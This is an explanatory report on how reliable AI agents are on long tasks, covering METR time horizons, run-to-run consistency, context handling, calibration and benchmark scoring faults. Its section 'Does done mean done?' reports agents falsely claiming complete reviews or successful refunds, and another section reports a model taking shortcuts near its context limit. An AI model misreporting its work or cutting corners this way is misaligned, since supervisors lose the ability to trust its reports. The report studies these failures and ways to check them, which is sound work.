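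Most of them also stopped before they had to. Sonnet finished early or wrongly declared the work done in 84 attempts, and step or time limits seriously constrained it in only 13. GPT-5.5 did the former in 90 attempts and ran into the limits in one, which explains why its completion rate was about the same with 150, 300 or 500 steps. (The label for stopping early is broad, because it includes stopping without checking the result well enough. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and people verified them.)

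Some failures came from forgetting. Agents often kept their findings only in their reasoning, in condensed form, and had lost the details by the time they produced the final document. The agent with the expense claim lost details of the daily allowance this way.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person needs to do the task, not the time the agent takes, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

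The measurement has four stages:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, an expert or a researcher estimates them.
2. The agent attempts each task several times. The version of the suite that METR used in early 2026 has about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long.
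3. Each attempt passes or fails, and METR checks suspicious passes for reward hacking.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, with the agent's chance of success going down as tasks get longer.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape, and two numbers define it for each agent. With t for the length of the task, h for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

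When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. Setting the chance to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of three hours. If β is 0.6, the curve is shallower and the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work one can safely leave to them. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although many users would want one, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

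Claude Opus 4.6, measured in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of somewhat more than one hour. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability p, and the number of steps n grew in proportion to human time, success would fall as p^n, and an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four. The measured success rate falls more gradually with task length, as one would expect if some long tasks suit the agent and some short ones don't.

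But part of that shallowness comes from the fitting method. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's data to show the model passing every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

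### The latest horizons

GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was two hours and 17 minutes. Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

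METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon, or the length of task that models can finish, now doubles every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year at about one in five.

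Results were worse on work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarizing an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, where six models tried some of the organization's real work tasks. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general capabilities index.

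For mid-tier models there is less to go on. METR's list of updates up to May 2026 includes Sonnet 4.5 but no later Sonnet.

### How much the horizons depend on METR's choices

METR thinks the choice of tasks in its suite matters more than anything else. About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours and 59 minutes to seven hours and 11 minutes, mostly because this removes a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can shift a result.

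The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. But METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

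The doubling time is much more reliable, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. It could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether human time is the right scale for task difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although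 both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth outside software too, including in computer use and self-driving, but at different absolute levels. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, while its successor, Opus 4.7, completed only 20% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. If a 50% horizon can be defined for OSWorld 2.0, it was at least 16 times shorter. Some of that gap comes from OSWorld 2.0's strict scoring.

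METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and the people who were timed doing them had no background knowledge of the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced employee may need much less time. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

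### Does a larger context window help?

A larger context window helps when an agent fails because it has lost information, since the best models are now good at finding passages in very long inputs. But it doesn't help when an agent never opens a new message, doesn't ask the user or doesn't check its work, and these account for most of the failures Yuan and colleagues describe.

Sinha and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by giving models both the plan and the knowledge a task required, leaving only the execution. For example, a model might get a table of numbers and be told at each turn which ones to add to a running total. The hundredth addition is no harder than the first. Models still failed when such tasks got longer, and limited ability to handle long contexts wasn't the only reason.

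The researchers found that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is another way in which errors aren't independent, and unlike repair, it makes long tasks harder than p^n would suggest. Larger models were no less prone to it, but letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect and allowed it to carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. This is a reason to use a higher effort setting on long jobs, even when every step looks easy. A big window may also have a disadvantage, because it keeps the agent's errors in context. A summary that left them out might help, though it could also leave out something the agent needs.

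### Summaries and notes

Compaction replaces older parts of the session with a summary, written before it is clear which details the agent will need later. In the expense claim, "read the travel policy" could reasonably be the summary of the first few steps, but the agent would then have to reopen the policy to find the account codes or guess them.

These losses can compound just as errors do. As an invented example, suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping any given detail, and a long job goes through five summaries. A single detail then has a 77% chance of surviving, but if the final form depends on ten such details, the chance that all ten survive is only 8%. An agent can often recover a lost detail from the original document, but only if it detects that something is missing.

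An agent can also keep its own notes in files. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how this worked when the company redesigned Devin, its programming agent, for the new model. Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries and change logs without being asked, so Cognition considered removing some of its own memory software and relying on the model's notes. But the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition relied on the notes without its own compaction system. Occasionally the model spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

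Cognition thought better prompting would probably improve the notes, and newer models may write better ones anyway.

### Hurrying near the limit

Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 kept track of how much of its context window was left. As it approached the limit, it summarized its progress and settled on fixes more quickly, and it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong figures, so it could start to do this with plenty of room remaining.

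Instructions at the start of the conversation didn't stop this, so Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It then found it simpler to turn on the million-token window but cap each session at 200,000 tokens. With the limit apparently far away, the model worked normally, so in this case a larger window helped even though the agent never used the extra space.

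This is one company's account of its own product, with no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred. It fits Cognition's observation that Sonnet 4.5 ran many commands in parallel when its context was nearly empty and became more cautious as the context filled. This suggested to Cognition that the model had learned in training to anticipate how many tokens its commands would produce.

It is less clear whether later models still do this. Sonnet 4.6 often stopped early on OSWorld 2.0, but so did GPT-5.5, which is from a different developer, and the study didn't test whether the amount of remaining context played a role. *Working at the frontier*, a 2026 customer story from Anthropic, reports that Cognition left the more expensive Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, and describes the model as clear-headed in a messy context. On a migration that earlier models had failed to complete,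 Fable 5 first wrote down the conditions it had to preserve and then kept to them. This is encouraging, but it comes from Anthropic's marketing and concerns a flagship rather than a mid-tier model.

Cognition's workaround would make a good experiment. A tester could run the same long tasks twice on Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, keeping the token cap the same but changing the stated context window, and compare how many tasks the agent finishes in each run.

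## How consistent are agents, and do they report their failures?

An agent that scores 80% may pass the same four fifths of the tasks every time, or it may fail every task one time in five. A single run can't distinguish these cases, so testers repeat each task and report one of two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time.

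Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, so it also averages 80%. Over four runs, their results differ:

| Agent | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 99.8% | 0.8^4 = 41% |
| B | 80% | 98.7% | (1 + 0.6^4) / 2 = 56% |

Over ten runs, A's figure drops to 11%, while B's stays at 50% because half of its tasks never fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule:

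pass^k ≥ (average success rate)^k

The two sides are equal when every task has the same chance of success, as with agent A. A large gap means that the agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o passed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have passed only 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have almost always succeeded on a good number of tasks.

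Testers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, τ-bench's estimator is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.6. (Simply squaring 4/5 gives 0.64, and that shortcut comes out too high on average.) When k equals n, a task counts only if every run passed. The estimator also assumes that the tester resets the computer between runs, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Otherwise an agent might find the previous run's finished spreadsheet.

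Pass@k is the right measure for a user who can recognize a good attempt, such as a programmer with reliable automatic tests who runs an agent five times and keeps a version that passes. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming for business software, reports pass^5 instead of pass@k, on the grounds that engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked.

### Why an agent passes once and fails the next time

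*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) reports that GPT-5, given ten attempts at each OSWorld task, passed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. To find out why results varied between attempts, the researchers changed one factor at a time and ran each of 361 tasks three times per setting. The main models were GPT-5, the open model Kimi K2.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the mid-tier Claude model at the time. In the unmodified setting, Sonnet passed 70.2% of tasks on average and 61.2% all three times.

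Researchers considered three sources of variation in agents' performance: randomness in the model and the computer, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run.

Language models normally choose each token partly by chance. When the researchers removed this randomness from three smaller open models, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. OpenCUA's average pass rate was 25.9%, well above 18.0%, so its results still varied between runs, and some of that variation presumably came from the computer. Making the agent reuse one plan, written before its first run, didn't reliably help either.

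Trivial differences on the screen can make an agent less reliable. When the researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, Sonnet's three-out-of-three rate fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5's drop was about half as large and could have been due to chance, and Kimi's rate hardly changed.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect. One OSWorld task is to make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean in the open document or in all future ones. GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to specify what the grader checks, and people corrected 25 rewrites that had made a task impossible or trivial. In a separate test, agents could retry a failed task up to five times. Either they were told only that they had failed, or a simulated user told them what was wrong.

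| Setting | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with the plan refined once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

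*Share of OSWorld tasks passed in all three runs. With retries, a run passes if any of its attempts does.*

For the plans in the last two rows, a model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote advice for later runs. This helped GPT-5 most. Sonnet did worse with the first plan and roughly recovered with the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the advice for Sonnet was incomplete because Sonnet tends to solve tasks with code, whose effects may not show on the screen.

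These gains probably overstate what an ordinary user could achieve. The rewritten instructions and the simulated user's feedback both drew on OSWorld's grader, and part of the improvement comes from rewrites that just accommodate the grader's faults. One task asks for five addresses in Shenzhen, but the grader accepts exactly three, so the rewritten instruction asks for three. In another, Sonnet turned off screen dimming as instructed but failed because the grader checks the inactivity timeout instead. Retries also require someone to tell the agent that it failed, and a user may not know that it did. Still, the font example is a real ambiguity that would confuse a person too, and an agent could resolve it by asking.

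### Some failures repeat every time

The newest models are much more consistent on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks. It passed 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, and failed the other six every time. Its pass^5 was therefore 84% and its pass@5 was 88%, a gap of four points. GPT-5's gap was about 42 points, but that was measured over ten runs on a different set of tasks.

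Agents are still inconsistent on harder work. For Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), 26 models used code tools to answer each of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times. In August, the best model, Claude Opus 5, got 54% of the questions right all five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same 64% average as Opus, but it got 81% right at least once and only 41% right all five times. Sonnet 4.6 got 20% right all five times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that on long specialized tasks, an agent often finishes in some runs but not in others.

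An agent can get the same overall score twice while passing different tasks. In each of two runs, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of a 278-task subset of *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of individual interface elements, but 17.3% of the tasks (about 48) had a different result the second time.

In the office test, where the best models scored 98%, Artificial Analysis found that 29% to 54% of the losses of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. It concludes that retries don't help much. That seems a little strong, because the other 46% to 71% were on items that the model got right at least once. But a user would have to know which attempt was right to benefit from retrying.

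One way to choose among the attempts is by majority vote, but this works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, de la Gueronniere (2026) argues that it often isn't. He runs a benchmark of business tasks at the data company Toloka, and looked at tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed but failed at least twice. In about 74% of these cases, every failed run put the same wrong value in the same field. In one case, a guest had booked three bedrooms and got two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund in all five runs, but recorded it as a full refund in three and a partial one in two. The correct answer was "full", so a vote would have worked, but if "partial" had been more common, a vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

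Toloka sells data and evaluation services, and its answer key is uncertain in places. The analysis flags 187 tasks on which at least 12 of the 18 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Excluding these tasks raises the leading models' scores by 12 to 14 points. When several runs or models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the error may sometimes be in the benchmark.

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the result is right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, separates cases answered correctly every time from cases given the same wrong answer every time. Suppose Astra gave the same wrong result all five times on each of the six OSWorld tasks it never passed. Its runs would then agree on 48 tasks, and 42 of those results, or 87.5%, would be right. A single run was right 87.2% of the time, so in that case a user who ran each task five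 times and trusted only unanimous results would gain almost no accuracy.

### Does "done" mean done?

Agents seldom point out their own errors. In the office test, the prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Artificial Analysis found that 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation. A supervisor who checked only the attempts where the agent admitted a problem would have missed them.

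Many of these reports were probably simple mistakes. An agent that misreads 4,180 on the screen as 4,130 and copies it into the right cell has no sign that the work is wrong. A false report is worse when the agent's own record contradicts it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for such contradictions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

One study asked agents to review a set of files, such as auditing a billing service's code or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted in each model's context window, nothing was broken, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. A program then checked the agent's tool calls to see which files it had read, and one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4%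 of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |

*Runs out of 100 for each model, from Smyth and colleagues.*

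The two mid-tier models, Sonnet and Terra, left files unread more often than the more expensive models, Opus and Sol. However, the more expensive models were not consistently more honest about it. Among incomplete reviews, Opus's were misleading less often than Sonnet's (59% against 83%), but Sol's were misleading slightly more often than Terra's (95% against 90%).

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the material, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Requiring the agent to divide the work among subagents (copies that each take a part) increased the number of files read. But when the review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

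Smyth and colleagues think training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the work is complete. They didn't test this, but OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. However, the benchmark has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for everyday work.

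In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for cases in which the agent announced a refund or booking that the database didn't contain. This happened in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may explain the difference, though Advani cautions that one such domain can't establish the cause.

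The 87%, 80% and 45% figures count different things, so comparing them reveals little about which kind of work is worst. A supervisor also needs to know how often agents say "done" when they have succeeded. De la Gueronniere compared this with how often they say it when they have failed, and the two rates were within five points of each other for 16 of the 18 models. In his data, "done" therefore gave the user almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

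### Can an agent estimate its own chances?

A supervisor could instead ask for a probability of success. When a well-calibrated agent says "70%", it succeeds about 70% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested this approach on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a solution, then a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

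| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high, and subtracting a fixed amount would not fix them because they also barely separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given one of each, GPT's reviewer rated the correct solution higher 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before any work had begun did slightly better for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that seeing a plausible solution raises the reviewer's estimate. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, although the solution was wrong.

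Estimates of the chance of success made partway through a task weren't much use either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped. On one task, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible-looking one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave it 25%. The change failed. If a company accepted every solution with an estimate of at least 70%, ordinary review would let through 72% of the faulty ones and bug-hunting review 45%, but bug-hunting review would cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT, though, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so it didn't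 make the reviewer better at distinguishing them.

Good calibration alone wouldn't tell a supervisor which of an agent's results to keep. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor that always gives the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. For example, an agent that succeeds 35% of the time could report 35% confidence on every task, which wouldn't help the supervisor tell successes from failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more positive about using stated confidence to rank attempts. It found the ranking useful, even though stated confidence was again consistently too high.

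These three models are now old, but newer work hasn't reversed the finding. In October, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reported that agents overestimate their scores on average, though by less when they have more information about the task.

### What a supervisor can check

A second model that reads the agent's record can be misled by the same confident language. Advani asked five models to pick out false reports of success, using several prompts, one of which included the full task specification. Given one false report and one true success, no model ranked them correctly more than about 65% of the time. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs got 83% right on tasks it hadn't seen before. The classifier has to be trained on past attempts with known outcomes, and it makes enough errors that Advani recommends using it only to decide which attempts a person should look at first.

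Checking the result itself is more dependable. This means looking for the refund in the database, or opening the saved spreadsheet and comparing its figures with the source. Some claims about the process are also easy to verify. Smyth and colleagues found the unread files without using a model, because the tool calls showed which files the agent had opened. A company could run the same comparison on every review.

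Built-in checks can help agents complete more tasks. *PreAct* (2026) speeds up computer-use agents by replaying stored programs on tasks they have done before, with a verification step to catch bad programs. With that step switched off, the agent lost at least two tasks in each of five repetitions. Some of the stored programs ran to completion but scored zero.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes reporting the share of required checks that an agent ran in time. If the expense claim had 27 requirements and the agent checked 20 of them before submitting, its coverage would be 74%. This figure needs a breakdown by type of requirement, since all 20 checks could be of dates and amounts, with the attachments left unchecked. It also includes faulty checks, such as an agent looking again at the same blurry screenshot and misreading the same digit.

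## How far can a published score be trusted?

Published scores are usually good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but a lead of two or three points often means nothing. For a score to be reliable, the task has to be possible, the harness has to record what the agent did, the grader has to judge it correctly, and the report has to explain how the tester ran the test. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a pipeline in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* and point out that a fault at any stage can distort the score, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

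### Mistaken failures

Dong and colleagues checked whether agents had really failed in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models read the full record of each attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. Neither group saw the models' verdicts or the other group's.

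Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were benchmark errors. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader wrong | Task broken | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
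| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

On WebArena, one agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader still failed it. AssistantBench uses the open web, where an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery information. The OSWorld attempts used the version that XLANG Lab had spent two months repairing, so a fair number of faults remained after the repairs. WorkArena's graders read fields in a business database, which probably leaves less room for correct answers that the designers didn't expect.

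The 15.3% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the estimates for individual benchmarks are much less precise. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 attempts that everyone judged, Claude Sonnet thought 7.7% of the failures had been scored wrongly, GPT-5.5 and one group of people thought 13.5% had, and the other group thought 20.2% had. Dong and colleagues had deliberately included the hardest cases, but people who examine an attempt closely can evidently still disagree about whether it failed.

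### Can a reader just correct for this?

Suppose 15.3% of every agent's recorded failures should have been passes. A reported score of 80% would become about 83%, and a reported score of 20% would become about 32%. The lower score changes more because that agent has four times as many recorded failures.

This is only an illustration. A broken task doesn't show that the agent would have passed a working one. If the tester drops the broken tasks instead of counting them as passes, the 20% rises to just under 30%.

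A bigger problem is that Dong and colleagues didn't check any passes. Graders can also accept wrong answers. OSWorld 2.0's designers, for example, found that a check for a walking route would have accepted a driving route. At a reported score of 80%, undeserved passes amounting to less than 4% of all passes would be enough to cancel out the undeserved failures.

The share of failures that are mistaken also can't be the same for all agents, because the faults are in the tasks. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's tasks reject every answer. Those tasks make up 15% of the failures of an agent that scores 80%, but less than 4% of the failures of one that scores 20%. An agent that can do every other task scores 97%, and all of its failures are mistaken. Mistaken failures therefore matter most when a benchmark is close to saturation. GPT-6 Astra failed the same six of 50 OSWorld tasks in all five runs,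 and it would be worth checking how many of those six can be passed at all.

### The same model in another harness

Anthropic's revised OSWorld harness raised Sonnet 4.6 from 72.5% to 78.5%. It had nearly the same effect on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Steel.dev lists at 85.4%, up from 79.6%. If a change helps all models equally, comparisons on the new harness are still fair.

A list can mislead when it mixes old and new results. Digital Applied, a company, reported that Sonnet 4.6 was almost level at launch with the more expensive Opus 4.6, which scored 72.7%. Steel.dev's list uses the revised score for Sonnet but the original one for Opus, so the mid-tier model now appears to lead by almost six points. The revised score also puts Sonnet above GPT-5.4, at 75.0%, although Sonnet itself did not change. Vellum's *Claude Sonnet 5 Benchmarks Explained* credits Anthropic for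 disclosing the new method in its launch footnotes, but the footnote is easy to lose when someone copies the score into a ranking.

Harnesses can make a much larger difference than this. In 2025, XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's o3 passed between 9.1% and 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks, depending on how many steps it could take. Two systems built on o3 passed 53.1% and 56.0%, using frameworks that organized its work and added other components, such as a separate model for locating things on the screen. Those scores are for the whole system, so someone who uses o3 without the framework shouldn't expect them.

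The clearest demonstration that a score can depend on the harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. It doesn't test office software, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, has run the same models in two harnesses and published both results. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, and 100% means the model was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the other.

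The harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction when the session gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on the test harness. At first, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

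ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has results for an earlier version of Astra at every effort setting:

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
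| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

*Results on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, one run per setting. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.*

The effort setting changes the score by as much as 45 points in the standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. A tester who used only one harness would therefore misjudge how much effort matters in the other. Surprisingly, maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, which saves more than the extra reasoning costs.

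### Which harness is the right one?

OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, because that is how people use its models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The choice of settings can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra ahead, at 100% to Fable's 97.7%.

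OpenAI's argument is the better one for a buyer, because a score measured with a model's memory switched off isn't useful if the product leaves it on. A shared harness also isn't completely neutral, because it favors models that write good notes. But a developer that picks its own harness can keep adjusting it until the score looks good, and the test then partly measures the effort spent adjusting the harness. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, which seems the best solution.

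Comparisons across the two harnesses cause the most confusion. At the start of its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%, which Astra achieved with the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because the score rose by 55 points between the two models in the standard harness, and switching to the adapter added another 37.

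The same question applies to mid-tier models such as Sonnet 5.5, which ARC Prize lists at 72.4%. Sonnet would be slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if that score came from the standard harness, but 28 points behind if it came from an adapter. It probably came from an adapter, because the figures for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same list match their adapter results.

### How much could be luck?

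Even with perfect grading, a benchmark contains only a sample of the work an agent might do, and another set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different score. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

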